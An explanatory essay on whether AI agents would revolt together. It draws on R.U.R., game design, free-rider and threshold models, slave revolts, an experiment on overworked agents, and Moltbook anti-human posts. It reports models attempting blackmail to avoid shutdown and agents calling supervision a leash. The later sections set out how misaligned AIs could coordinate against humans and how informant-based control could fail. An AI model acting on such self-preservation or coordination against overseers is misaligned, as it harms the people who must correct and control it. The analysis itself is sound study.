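# Would sentient machines revolt together? Collective uprisings, local factions and what makes AI agents side with one another

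## What a galaxy-wide machine revolt would require

A machine revolt is joint action by artificial agents to end or escape the authority of those who control them. Writers have imagined such revolts for about as long as the word "robot" has existed, often assuming that the machines would all be on one side. Whether real machines would unite depends on their aims, how easily an outsider could change those aims, whether they treat one another as allies and how well they can communicate. The same questions apply within a single city, but distance makes coordination harder across a galaxy.

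The word "robot" spread around the world with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923. In the play, a factory on a remote island makes artificial workers and sells them to every country, and governments buy them as soldiers. After the mail stops, the managers learn that robots at Havre have founded an organisation and issued a manifesto to all the robots in the world, and that robots have seized the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. By the epilogue, only one human is still alive.

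Before that, the general manager, Domin, briefly believes that the revolt has failed, because the mail boat is arriving on time. He announces that every country will in future have its own factory, making "National Robots" with their own colour and language, and that the managers will stir up misunderstandings until each robot hates all robots with a different factory mark. "So humanity will be safe," he concludes. But the boat carries only leaflets ordering robots to kill all mankind.

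The play only partly supports Domin's assumption that the robots rose together because they were alike. Dr. Gall, one of his scientists, regrets making their faces "too much alike", but only because a hundred thousand identical faces are a dreadful sight. Domin himself tells a visitor in the first act that the factory makes finer and coarser grades, from manual labourers to a typist who knows four languages. The robots had also served different masters. The bundle of newspapers with the Havre manifesto also reports that robot infantry fired on a crowd in Madrid on behalf of the government. The robots did share a manufacturer and a secret formula, and they were all property.

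These details come from Paul Selver's translation. According to the website Robot100 (2023), Selver left out passages and whole characters from the Czech text, and Čapek was dissatisfied with the result. Čapek also did not mean the play as a forecast. In a reply to critics, quoted on Seton Hill University's page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he wrote that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots."

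### Models, instances and agents

Suppose a country has a million household robots from three rival makers. Each maker has trained its own model, an AI system whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The first maker's model runs in 500,000 robots, the second's in 300,000 and the third's in 200,000.

The country then has three models and a million instances. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and memory. The robots at number 12 and number 14 may have identical weights and still know different things, because one has learned that the baby wakes at five and the other that its owner shouts. An agent is an instance, or a system built on one, that pursues a task by taking actions, such as a robot clearing the table. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a similar international standard definition, in which an agent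 is an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts towards its goals. That definition doesn't mention feeling. The machine population is all the artificial agents in the country, including household robots.

Real AI agents would be harder to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one actor or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues would decide by asking which of them shared goals.

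*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the same difficulty about counting AI systems. People can transmit, clone or fork an AI system, so an individual need not be tied to a particular piece of hardware. Counting hardware instead is unreliable when one computer runs several models. "Most of the machines revolted" therefore has no definite meaning unless it is clear whether the count is of models, instances or bodies.

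### Four events that look like a revolt

Suppose one morning 400,000 of the million robots stop work and lock their owners out of their homes. At least four different things could have happened, though newspapers would call any of them a revolt.

The robots may have rebelled in parallel, each acting for the same reason, perhaps a new rule that robots are scrapped after two years, but without contact with the rest. They may have coordinated, with each robot joining partly because it expected others to join. A single hive mind with 400,000 bodies may have made the decision. Or an outsider may have commandeered the robots, in which case the revolt had little to do with their own aims.

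An investigator could tell these apart by checking the records and asking how a robot would have behaved if it had been out of contact that morning.

| Event | A robot out of contact with the others | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel rebellion | Refuses anyway | The same trigger in every robot and no messages between them |
| Coordinated revolt | Probably keeps working, since it has no reason to expect company | Messages or a shared signal beforehand, with some robots waiting for others to move |
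| Hive mind | Stops, or carries on as a separate agent | One decision, with no persuasion and no dissenters |
| Commandeering | Keeps working unless the intruder has already reached it | Instructions or altered weights from outside; work resumes once engineers remove them |

If a flaw in one maker's model caused the refusals, only that maker's robots should refuse. Refusals by robots from all three makers would suggest a shared grievance, communication between the robots, or an intruder with access to all of them.

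But records can mislead. In a story told by Arbel and colleagues, an assistant appears in the logs with a build number that nobody will claim, and the small open-source agents had shut down months before the investigation began. Arbel and colleagues expect agents whose actions might attract liability to hide who was involved, and rebels would have at least as much reason to do so. Experiments on isolated robots would be harder to fake than records.

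The categories can also overlap, as in *R.U.R.* Gall has secretly given a few hundred robots a more irritable, more human temperament. The business manager, Busman, works out that this is about one robot in a million and dismisses it as irrelevant. According to the managers, the ordinary robots have no will of their own. They receive a manifesto worded as an order ("we command you") and carry it out. On this reading, a few hundred discontented robots commandeered hundreds of millions of obedient ones, and only a small part of the uprising was a revolt. But the managers were wrong about much else, and they may have been wrong about the ordinary robots too.

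An early version of *Stellaris*, a strategy game about rival galactic empires, included a galaxy-wide rebellion of "synths", its sapient robots. Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #72* questioned why rebelling synths would threaten a whole galaxy, since a handful of rebels from a handful of empires could hardly have amassed the fleets needed. The designers replaced the rebellion with an ancient AI that broadcasts a signal to commandeer machines everywhere.

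Revolts themselves became local. Under the rules Paradox Interactive later described, an uprising starts inside one empire that relies heavily on robots and has developed advanced AI, and warning signs always come first. Granting the machines citizen rights prevents an uprising, while a late attempt to shut them down can trigger one. Most empires with synths never experience one. The designers wanted an enjoyable game and had found the old crisis frustrating to play, so their rules are not evidence about real machines. But their question about the fleets is still worth answering. Čapek's answer was that governments had already armed the robots.

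### Conditions for a coordinated revolt

A coordinated revolt needs a motive, compatible aims, a belief that enough others will act, and the means to act together.

Sentience bears mainly on the motive. A sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad to it, so it has interests that others can harm and may have a grievance. In the first act of *R.U.R.*, the typist robot Sulla, who apparently has nothing to lose, agrees to go to the dissecting room, where she would "cease to move". Gall is meanwhile developing "pain nerves", but only because robots that feel nothing break their hands in machinery. Ten years later he pricks one of his altered robots, Radius, with a needle and tells him that he will be ground to powder. Radius now has something to lose. He starts at the needle, trembles at the threat and sweats with fear, and he has also announced that he does not want a master.

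Machines may not need to be sentient to rebel. An agent with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it after being switched off, so the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown whether or not it feels anything. Arbel and colleagues make this point, and say explicitly that their argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious or sentient. They also cite simulations in which existing models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, though those were individual systems in artificial scenarios, and nobody has shown that such systems are sentient. A contributor to *Machine Rebellion*, a discussion thread on a video-game forum, expresses the common view that robots without sentience could not truly revolt, and would turn hostile only through instructions, mistakes or use in war. This is true by definition if a revolt requires a felt grievance, but it is doubtful as a prediction about behaviour.

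The difference matters more for the remedy. If a robot rebels because its treatment hurts, better treatment may remove the reason, as citizen rights are meant to do in *Stellaris*. Kindness won't stop an agent whose goal conflicts with its owner's, although a penalty or a bargain might. Sentience also doesn't help machines coordinate. The robot at number 14 may suffer from its owner's shouting without the robot at number 12 caring, and two machines that feel nothing can still exchange messages and carry out a plan.

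The rebels need compatible aims, but not identical ones. There must be at least one outcome that all of them prefer to the present arrangement. Robots that want to leave domestic service and robots that want wages for it could both support a strike, then disagree about the settlement. Robots that want to keep serving their households have no reason to join either group.

An agent must also believe that enough others will act. Knowing a plan is different from having common knowledge of it, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that the robots at numbers 12 and 14 would each stop work if the other did, but not alone, since a lone refuser goes back to the factory for repair. Number 12 sends a private message proposing noon, and number 14 replies that it agrees. Number 14 cannot be sure that its reply arrived, so it cannot be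 sure that number 12 will act. If number 12 sends a confirmation, it does not know whether that message arrived either. Each further message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge, but no number of messages makes the plan common knowledge.

A siren that sounds while both robots are in their front gardens, in full view of each other, solves the problem. Each hears it, sees that the other hears it, and sees that the other has seen this. The factory whistle in *R.U.R.* works similarly. The robots get their instructions from leaflets, but they begin their attack on the managers' house when the whistle blows at the wrong hour, and every robot within earshot hears it at the same moment. Real agents would probably act without full common knowledge if they thought the others were very likely to move. Even then, some might hold back and let the rest take the risks.

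The means include weapons, channels of communication and whatever the machines need to keep running. An AI system cannot run without computing power, as Arbel and colleagues point out, so a maker that controls the data centre behind its robots could stop them all without a fight. In *R.U.R.* the managers think they have similar leverage, since the robots cannot manufacture successors without old Rossum's manuscript, but Domin's wife has already burned it. The robots win anyway, but they cannot replace themselves. A year later eight million have died, and none of the rest are expected to survive beyond twenty years.

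### When only some of the machines rise

A local faction is a part of the machine population that acts together while the rest stays out or opposes it. One forms when some condition holds in only part of the population. Suppose only the first maker scraps its robots after two years, so 500,000 robots have a motive, and they all want the same thing. If 200,000 of them can message one another, and the owners of half of those can't cut the robots' power, the revolt involves 100,000 robots, a tenth of the total.

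The other 900,000 stay out for different reasons, and those reasons affect what they do next. A robot that shares the grievance but hasn't heard about the revolt may join once it does, while a robot whose aims conflict with the rebels' may fight them. Whether a local revolt spreads or turns into a war between machines depends largely on how many robots of each kind there are.

The conditions may also be linked. In a monoculture, the robots are so alike in design that what affects one affects nearly all. A motive that appears in one is therefore likely to appear in almost every other, and the robots probably share the same channels and weak points. Such a population is more likely to revolt everywhere or not at all.

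Domin's National Robots were meant to break up a monoculture. Separate languages would have made it harder for robots to learn each other's intentions, and hatred between brands would have given them opposing aims. The plan did nothing about the motive or the means. It also fails on the managers' own figures. Shortly before Domin announces it, his colleague Hallemeier says that robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and that a hundredth of them would be enough to win. He then toasts a hundred new factories. If those factories had eventually produced equal shares of the world's robots, each nation's robots would have made up that hundredth. If one nation's robots had revolted, people would have depended on the other ninety-nine nations' robots to stop them, and Domin's plan gave those robots a reason to hate the rebels but no reason to protect people.

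## Why a shared grievance does not guarantee a shared revolt

Suppose all three makers now scrap their robots after two years. All million household robots have the same reason to rebel, and each would gain if a revolt ended the rule. But a robot would gain just as much if it sat the revolt out. It has no need to take the risk if it expects the others to win without it, and joining would only get it scrapped sooner if it expects them to lose. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

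In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group may all want something and still fail to get it, because each can enjoy the result without contributing. Tullock (1971) applied this argument to uprisings in *The paradox of revolution*. His reasoning implies that hardly anyone should ever join a revolution, although revolutions do happen.

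### The free-rider calculation

In its simplest form, the theory is that an agent joins a revolt if

(its effect on the odds of victory × the value of victory to it) + any private reward > its expected cost

Suppose victory is worth 1,000 to each robot, in whatever units measure what robots care about. Each extra rebel raises the chance of victory by one in a million, so a revolt of all million robots is certain to win. Each rebel's expected loss is 10, perhaps because it has a 1% chance of losing something worth 1,000. A robot's expected gain from joining is one millionth of 1,000, or 0.001, which is ten thousand times smaller than its expected loss, so it doesn't join. The other 999,999 robots reason the same way, although if they had all joined, each would have gained 1,000 for an expected loss of 10.

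Making the robots more miserable barely changes this. If the makers cut the two years to one and victory becomes worth 2,000, the gain from joining rises to 0.002. Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, accordingly finds no consistent link between how deprived a population is and how likely it is to overthrow its rulers. But he also criticises Tullock for overlooking unintended revolutions, which can grow out of individual acts that carry little risk, such as a robot mislaying its recall notice. If half a million robots did that, the scrapping rule might collapse even though none of them had decided to revolt.

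Private rewards can also persuade a robot to join a revolt, provided that only participants receive them. Olson called these selective incentives. Rebels who had captured a charging depot could refuse to charge any robot that had not joined, but the first robot to try to capture the depot would have to act without that incentive. Tullock's analysis also allows for rewards for opposing the revolt, and even for the entertainment value of taking part. A maker could use batteries it already owns to reward robots that report plotters.

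Escape is easier to explain than overthrow because a robot that walks out of the house and isn't caught is free whatever the others do. Many robots might leave on the same day in a parallel rebellion, but the scrapping rule would still apply to every robot that stayed behind.

Suppose that a robot counts every other robot's gain as equal to its own. Its effect on the odds is still one in a million, but victory is worth 1,000 to each of a million robots, a total of one billion. The expected gain is 1,000, more than the 10 it loses by joining, so it joins. It would break even if it gave each other robot about 1% of the weight it gives itself, and at 2% the expected gain would be about 20, so it would still join. A larger population weakens the selfish motive but not this one, because the number of beneficiaries grows as each robot's effect on the odds shrinks.

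Concern for other robots would motivate a revolt only if it excluded the owners. If a million owners would each lose 1,000 from a robot victory, a robot that counted everyone equally would find that their losses cancelled the robots' gains, and it would stay out to avoid the burden of joining. Copies of one model might care about one another in this partial way, but the arithmetic gives no reason to assume they do.

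### Backups and indifference to deletion

A human rebel risks death, but a robot with a nightly backup might lose no more than a day's memories if its owner destroyed it. If that day is worth 1 instead of 1,000, the same 1% risk means an expected loss of 0.01 instead of 10. That is still ten times the selfish gain of 0.001, so the robot would still stay out of the revolt. Backups would make a much bigger difference to a robot with a little concern for others, since a weight of about one part in 100,000 on their interests would now be enough for it to join.

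It also matters who keeps the backups. Rebels risk less if they control them. If the maker does, it may be able to use them to deter revolt, because it can delete them or restore every rebel from a copy saved before the trouble began. It could also alter the weights, and a robot might dread coming back with different aims more than not coming back at all.

An agent that doesn't mind deletion is harder to deter, but it may also have no reason to rebel. It could have nothing to lose by rebelling, so even a gain of 0.001 would make revolt worthwhile. In this example, though, the grievance is about scrapping, and a robot that doesn't mind being scrapped gains nothing from ending the rule unless scrapping would interrupt some other goal.

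### Thresholds and cascades

So far, each robot has stood to lose the same amount by joining, and has had the same effect on the odds of success, however many others had joined. In a real revolt, both would change as more robots joined. For example, a factory could collect one disobedient robot far more easily than 100,000.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined an agent's threshold as the number or share of others who must already have joined a collective action before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that agent. His main example was a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he thought the model could also apply to strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, since they have more to lose if few others strike. Similarly, a robot on a monthly lease might have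 a higher threshold than one whose owner relies on it for meals.

Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. The process continues until all hundred are rioting.

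He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person breaks a window, as before, but nobody else will join when only one person is rioting, so the riot ends there. The crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a troublemaker among solid citizens. A government could make the same mistake if it saw one robot smash its charging dock and concluded that the others were content.

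The calculation works for any set of thresholds. If r(t) is the share of the population that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or below will have joined by the next step. The revolt stops growing when the share that has joined, r, equals F(r), the share with thresholds at or below r, because everyone willing to join a revolt of that size is already in it.

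If all hundred agents are identical, each with a threshold of 50, nobody goes first, so nothing happens, however strongly they feel. But suppose a faulty update makes 50 of them stop work at once, and the others can't tell the malfunction from a strike. Their threshold has been reached, so the other 50 all join. If the fault had hit only 49, none would have followed. A varied population can therefore produce a revolt of almost any size, whereas in an identical one nobody joins until enough members have stopped at the same time, and then all the rest do.

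A group can share a strong grievance and still not revolt if nobody is willing to go first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which every member has a threshold of one, meaning each would riot if just one other person did. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody starts. Granovetter's original crowd has an average threshold of 49.5, which implies far weaker interest in rioting, yet everyone in it riots.

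Macy and Evtushenko doubted that people obey their thresholds so exactly. They allowed each member to act by mistake now and then, with a probability of joining equal to

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the member's threshold and L is the share of the group already active, both in percentages, and m measures how strictly members keep to their thresholds. Members can also drop out again. If m is 0.1, the looser of the paper's two main settings, and every robot has a threshold of 20%, about 12% act at random in the first round, before anyone else is active. This makes others more likely to join, and the expected share rises to 31%, then 75%, then almost everyone. With a threshold of 50%, fewer than 1% act at any time and the revolt never starts. Random behaviour can therefore start a revolt in an identical population, but only if the threshold is low enough.

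In their model the members make these mistakes independently, which may be the wrong assumption for machines that share weights. If one household robot misreads a power cut as the start of an uprising, every robot of that model that sees the same power cut may do the same. That could be the shock that moves 50 at once. But robots that share weights don't necessarily share a threshold. The robot at number 14 may have a different threshold from the one at number 12 because its owner shouts.

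Agents also respond only to what they can see. Granovetter's riot would stop at one person if the person with threshold 1 were around the corner. Macy and Evtushenko explain that a cascade can get stuck inside one cluster of a network because the next agent in line sees only the activity around it. A robot that would stop work if it knew that 1,000 others had stopped across the country will keep working if it knows only about the three that have stopped on its own street.

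### Hidden discontent and the revolutions of 1989

Nobody can see another person's threshold, and people with a grievance have good reason to hide theirs. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their wish for change as long as the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. This makes the opposition look weaker than it is, which gives people a further reason to keep quiet. A government that appears unshakeable may then collapse after a trivial event slightly increases the opposition's apparent size.

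Communist governments across eastern Europe fell within months of one another in 1989, surprising their leaders, their opponents and foreign observers. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran argued that the people of these countries had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. By hiding their hostility, they had made governments they despised look invincible. Once enough of them lost their fear, open opposition could grow explosively. In the online magazine Persuasion, he gives an earlier example of how badly even the best-placed observers can misjudge those chances. Weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

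Afterwards such a revolution looks inevitable, because people can finally voice the grievances they had been hiding. This makes Kuran's theory hard to test. An observer can't easily tell whether a quiet population is content or waiting, and after the collapse people who had been fairly content have reasons to claim they were always opposed.

Robots might have even more reason than citizens to hide what they want. A citizen who complains to a pollster may lose a job, but if a robot complains, its maker may take it back and change it so that it no longer does. A maker that asked its robots whether they were happy would learn very little, even if a million said yes. But unlike a government, the maker can copy a robot and question the copy alone, as many times as it likes, though a capable robot might suspect a test.

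Similar machines may also find it harder to hide discontent from one another. An East German who hated the government could not infer from this that the neighbours hated it too. If a robot resents the scrapping rule and knows that 500,000 others run on the same weights under the same rule, it has fairly good evidence that they resent it too, but it still doesn't know whether they will act.

### Saint-Domingue in 1791 and Virginia in 1831

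Slave revolts are the obvious human comparison, which *R.U.R.* also brings to mind. The comparison concerns how people coordinate under others' control, not the moral status of machines. Most slave revolts stayed local. If a shared grievance were enough to unite people, slave societies would have been in constant general revolt.

In August 1791 enslaved people rose on the northern plain of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. The colony held roughly half a million enslaved people. Leaders from many plantations had met to plan the rising, and within weeks the rebels had burned hundreds of estates. The revolution that followed ended slavery in the colony and, in 1804, French rule. Virginia had nearly as many enslaved people, about 470,000, when Nat Turner led a revolt in Southampton County in August 1831. Probably fewer than a hundred joined him, and white militias broke the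 revolt within about two days.

Work on the sugar estates of Saint-Domingue was exceptionally deadly, so the grievances were not identical. But historians have mostly explained the difference by other factors. Eugene Genovese compared revolts across the Americas in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), and several of the conditions he thought favoured large ones were present in Saint-Domingue and weak or absent in Virginia. Sugar estates often held one or two hundred enslaved people, while about twenty was typical in the American South. In Saint-Domingue the enslaved outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one, while Virginia had a white majority. The French Revolution had also set the colony's white factions against one another and against the free people of colour, many of whom owned slaves themselves.

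These conditions fit the threshold model well. On a large estate, a person could see many others and talk to them without travelling. Being in the majority made it safer to join a revolt of any given size. A divided ruling class made a revolt more likely to succeed and made success easier to believe in. In *The Black Jacobins* (1938), C. L. R. James had emphasised the concentration of workers, likening those on the northern sugar estates to a modern proletariat. A household robot that is alone with a family all day is in a position closer to that of someone on a small Virginia farm, unless it can talk to other robots by radio.

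Even in the Haitian Revolution, slaves and former slaves fought on opposing sides. The revolt began in the north. In the west, white colonists and free people of colour each armed slaves to fight for them. Spain and Britain later invaded the colony. Toussaint Louverture, the revolution's best-known general, fought for Spain before changing sides in 1794 to fight for France. Two of the revolt's early leaders, Jean-François and Biassou, stayed with Spain, which left former slaves who had risen together in opposing armies.

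### Unequal treatment and local factions

Unequal treatment can also confine a revolt to one place by giving robots different thresholds. Suppose a hundred robots have the same weights, and 50 of them work in a harbour district and 50 in the hills. The harbour robots unload ships until they break, and their thresholds run from 0 to 49. The hill robots tend gardens, and each has a threshold of 60. A revolt that starts at the harbour spreads to all 50 robots there and then stops, because the hill robots won't join fewer than 60. The rebels remain a local faction even though the robots that stayed out have the same weights.

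Now suppose that ten of the hill robots get a harder master, and their thresholds fall to 50, 51, 52 and so on up to 59. When the harbour revolt reaches 50 robots, the ten join one after another, bringing the total to 60. The 40 gardeners then join too. Mistreating ten more robots has added fifty to the revolt. The gardeners still have little to complain about, but they may join because they now expect the rebels to win and don't want to be on the losing side.

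Whoever controls the robots can therefore contain a revolt without treating all of them well. Raising the thresholds of a few robots in the middle of the sequence would be enough, but Kuran's work suggests that nobody would know which ones they were. The harbour robots might also contain the revolt themselves by hiding its size from outsiders, since secrecy protects the early rebels but keeps the hill robots from knowing how many have joined.

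### An experiment on badly treated AI agents

In early 2026 three economists at Stanford, Chicago and Swinburne universities tested whether the way AI agents are treated can change what they say about the system they work in. They published the results in a blog post, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from three companies, and the main experiment took 3,680 sessions.

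Each agent learned that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. The researchers varied four things independently:

- **Work:** a manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- **Pay:** the workers received equal credits, or unequal ones based on performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-operated system.
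- **Manner:** the manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** the agents either heard nothing about consequences or heard that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Afterwards, each agent rated its agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The largest effect was on agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution, trade unions and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment, but the other two models did not. "Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished the overworked agents' writings. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference. The researchers identified the work itself as the main cause,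 although a report in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, emphasized the threats of shutdown.

The changes were small, about 2% to 5% on the seven-point scale, or roughly a tenth to a third of a point. The reported Cohen's d for Claude was −0.6, by convention a medium to large effect. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the usual spread of the answers, so a shift this small can only produce a d that large if the answers vary little from one session to the next. Agents running on the same model seem to have responded much alike. Closely bunched thresholds for action would show a similar pattern, but a survey answer is not a threshold for action.

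In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a note for a future instance of themselves, then gave the notes to new agents with the easier work. Those that received notes from overworked agents also expressed more radical views on average. The hill robots might therefore pick up a grievance from a file written in the harbour, without ever suffering the treatment that caused it. However, the agents wrote the notes because the researchers asked them to, and the notes rarely mentioned politics. In one, Gemini warned of arbitrary rules and of having no voice, then advised its reader to "simply execute the task as given".

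The agents may have been echoing human texts. Language models learn from human writing, including complaints about bad jobs, and a prompt about a pointlessly demanding manager is likely to elicit similar complaints. The researchers accept that the agents were in a sense role-playing, and they don't claim that the agents are conscious. A reader commented below the post that human class consciousness rests on material interests, bodies and economic dependence, and that these agents have none of them. Some agents also showed signs of knowing that they were in a study, which may have affected their answers.

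If the objection is right, the experiment is poor evidence that the agents had a grievance. The effect could still be harmful. Agents that have learned the same role from similar texts might all take it up when they are treated the same way, and a role can affect actions as well as words. The researchers suggest that such agents might shirk or sabotage their work, but they left that question for later studies. The experiment also didn't give any agent the chance to give something up to join others, so it can't show whether a badly treated agent would take part in a revolt or leave it to the rest.

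### Talk of uprising on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there had posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and founded a religion about crustaceans, and screenshots had spread around the world. The agents' apparent common cause may have come from people, who had set them up and could prompt them to post whatever they liked. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and journalists found that a flaw let people post directly as any agent.

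Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes its posts irregular. Li measured this irregularity in the 9,838 accounts that posted at least five times in the first two weeks. By this test, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% showed human influence and 29.9% were unclear.

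These percentages describe accounts, so they can't be used to work out what share of the uprising talk came from people. The evidence on that is less direct. A security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the breach to 0.06% afterwards, a steeper drop than for any other viral topic Li followed. Li concludes that people had been driving the anti-human posts. A cluster of 118 identical posts with the slogan "No more humans" came entirely from accounts with very irregular timing.

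Li's conclusion is plausible, but the method has weaknesses. The first account to post anti-human material fell into the unclear group, so the case for human authorship rests mainly on the drop after the shutdown, and a genuine trend among agents can also fade in a week. The study also contradicts itself about the restart. One passage says the accounts under human influence came back first, which supports the classification, but another says the autonomous agents resumed before the humans returned. Even an agent that posts on a regular schedule may be repeating opinions a person gave it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the configuration files that shape what Moltbook agents believe and how they respond. An owner could write "you resent humans" into such a file once, and the agent would post about it every four hours.

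The talk continued after the first weeks. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) examined more than a million posts from the site's archive up to April 2026, using another AI model, GPT-5.1, to classify sentences that made general claims about humans. Of the 5,248 judgments on morality, friendliness, competence and autonomy, more than two thirds were about competence, and most of those were unfavourable. The usual complaint was that humans are slow, inattentive and bad at checking an agent's work. A deliberate search found a small set of openly hostile posts. One described human supervision as a leash, and agents replied in support.

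Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that hostile language was spreading. They found 36 posts that used words such as "meatbags" for humans and received comments. On 11 of these, commenters repeated the same kind of word, including five commenters who had not used one before. The numbers are small, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that one post caused another. They warn that some of the hostile posts may be stylised or written in character.

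An agent gives up almost nothing by posting a manifesto on Moltbook, whereas the free-rider calculation put the expected loss from revolt at 10. An agent unwilling to sacrifice anything for a cause may still be happy to write about it. These studies report posts and replies, and neither describes a group of agents that refused work together to escape human control. The site was also a poor place to organise. In Li's data, when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks.

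Loud talk can still matter if other agents use it to judge how many have joined. Four Moltbook accounts posted roughly 131,000 comments, nearly a third of all those Li analysed, and almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator, although their comments were more varied than one might expect from a single source. The accounts were not calling for revolt, but a robot that counted accounts to decide whether its threshold had been reached could mistake one person for a crowd. In a population of a hundred identical robots with a threshold of 50, fifty such accounts would be enough to set off all of them.

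## Whether machines with different aims would take the same side

The robots in the earlier examples shared a grievance. Suppose instead that the makers' training went wrong in different ways. The first maker's 500,000 robots (faction A) care only about cleanliness and want to pave the whole country, because pavement is easy to sweep. The other two makers' robots (faction B) care only about gardens and want to plant every acre. People, who are in charge for now, want neither outcome.

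Both factions are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Their goals also conflict, since B can't plant ground that A has paved. One proposal for controlling advanced AI systems is to exploit such conflicts by rewarding each system for exposing the others. Domin's National Robots in *R.U.R.* were a cruder version of this idea. The idea works only if the factions can't resolve their conflict in a way that harms people.

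### The argument for an alliance

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that machines with different aims could settle their differences and ally against humans. It imagines many artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broadly human abilities or better, with none far ahead of the rest. The argument needs three premises: each faction would gain if people lost control, the factions could agree on how to divide what they gained, and each could trust the others to keep the agreement.

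The first premise is the easiest to accept. If people leave each of two factions 5% of the land, splitting the whole country evenly would give each faction ten times as much. The factions wouldn't have to like each other to gain from this split, though neither would get everything it wanted.

Together the machines might also be very powerful. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky concludes that spreading AIs among many owners would not protect people if the AIs joined forces, but he starts by assuming that they would. In a footnote he suggests that they could coordinate by opening email accounts. Email would let one AI propose a deal to another, but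 it would give the second AI no reason to believe that the first would honour it.

For the second premise, *A Common-Sense Case* tells a story about a tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. But the nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and they have a treaty to negotiate. At each meeting they can trade away the tribe's offer for something they want more, and the tribe isn't there to make a better one. Machines that negotiate in milliseconds might do the same with offers from people.

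Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the third premise, which is about trust, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trust to represent them. People could not join such a deal because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one. Robbing people also wouldn't necessarily damage an AI's reputation with other AIs, just as a farmer's neighbours don't think him a thief for taking eggs from a hen.

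Another part of the supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, compares people to children governing a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest.

### Rivals and informers

The first premise leaves out what happens after the machines win. Once people are gone, every acre that A gains is one that B loses, so the factions that fought people together become each other's enemies. Two versions of one model could also be enemies. If the next update would make A's robots prefer brick to concrete, the present robots may have a more urgent reason to sabotage the update than to fight people.

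A faction could also gain by informing on another. If B reported A's plot, people might dismantle A and trust B with more of the country. And if A were about to seize every power station, B would have as much reason to stop it as people would. If there were many rivals, the others might all ally against whichever one came closest to winning.

A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* argues that AIs partly aligned with people would probably side with them, while the rest would ally against them out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The commenter also objects to the colonial story, because colonial powers constantly fought one another and local peoples chose sides.

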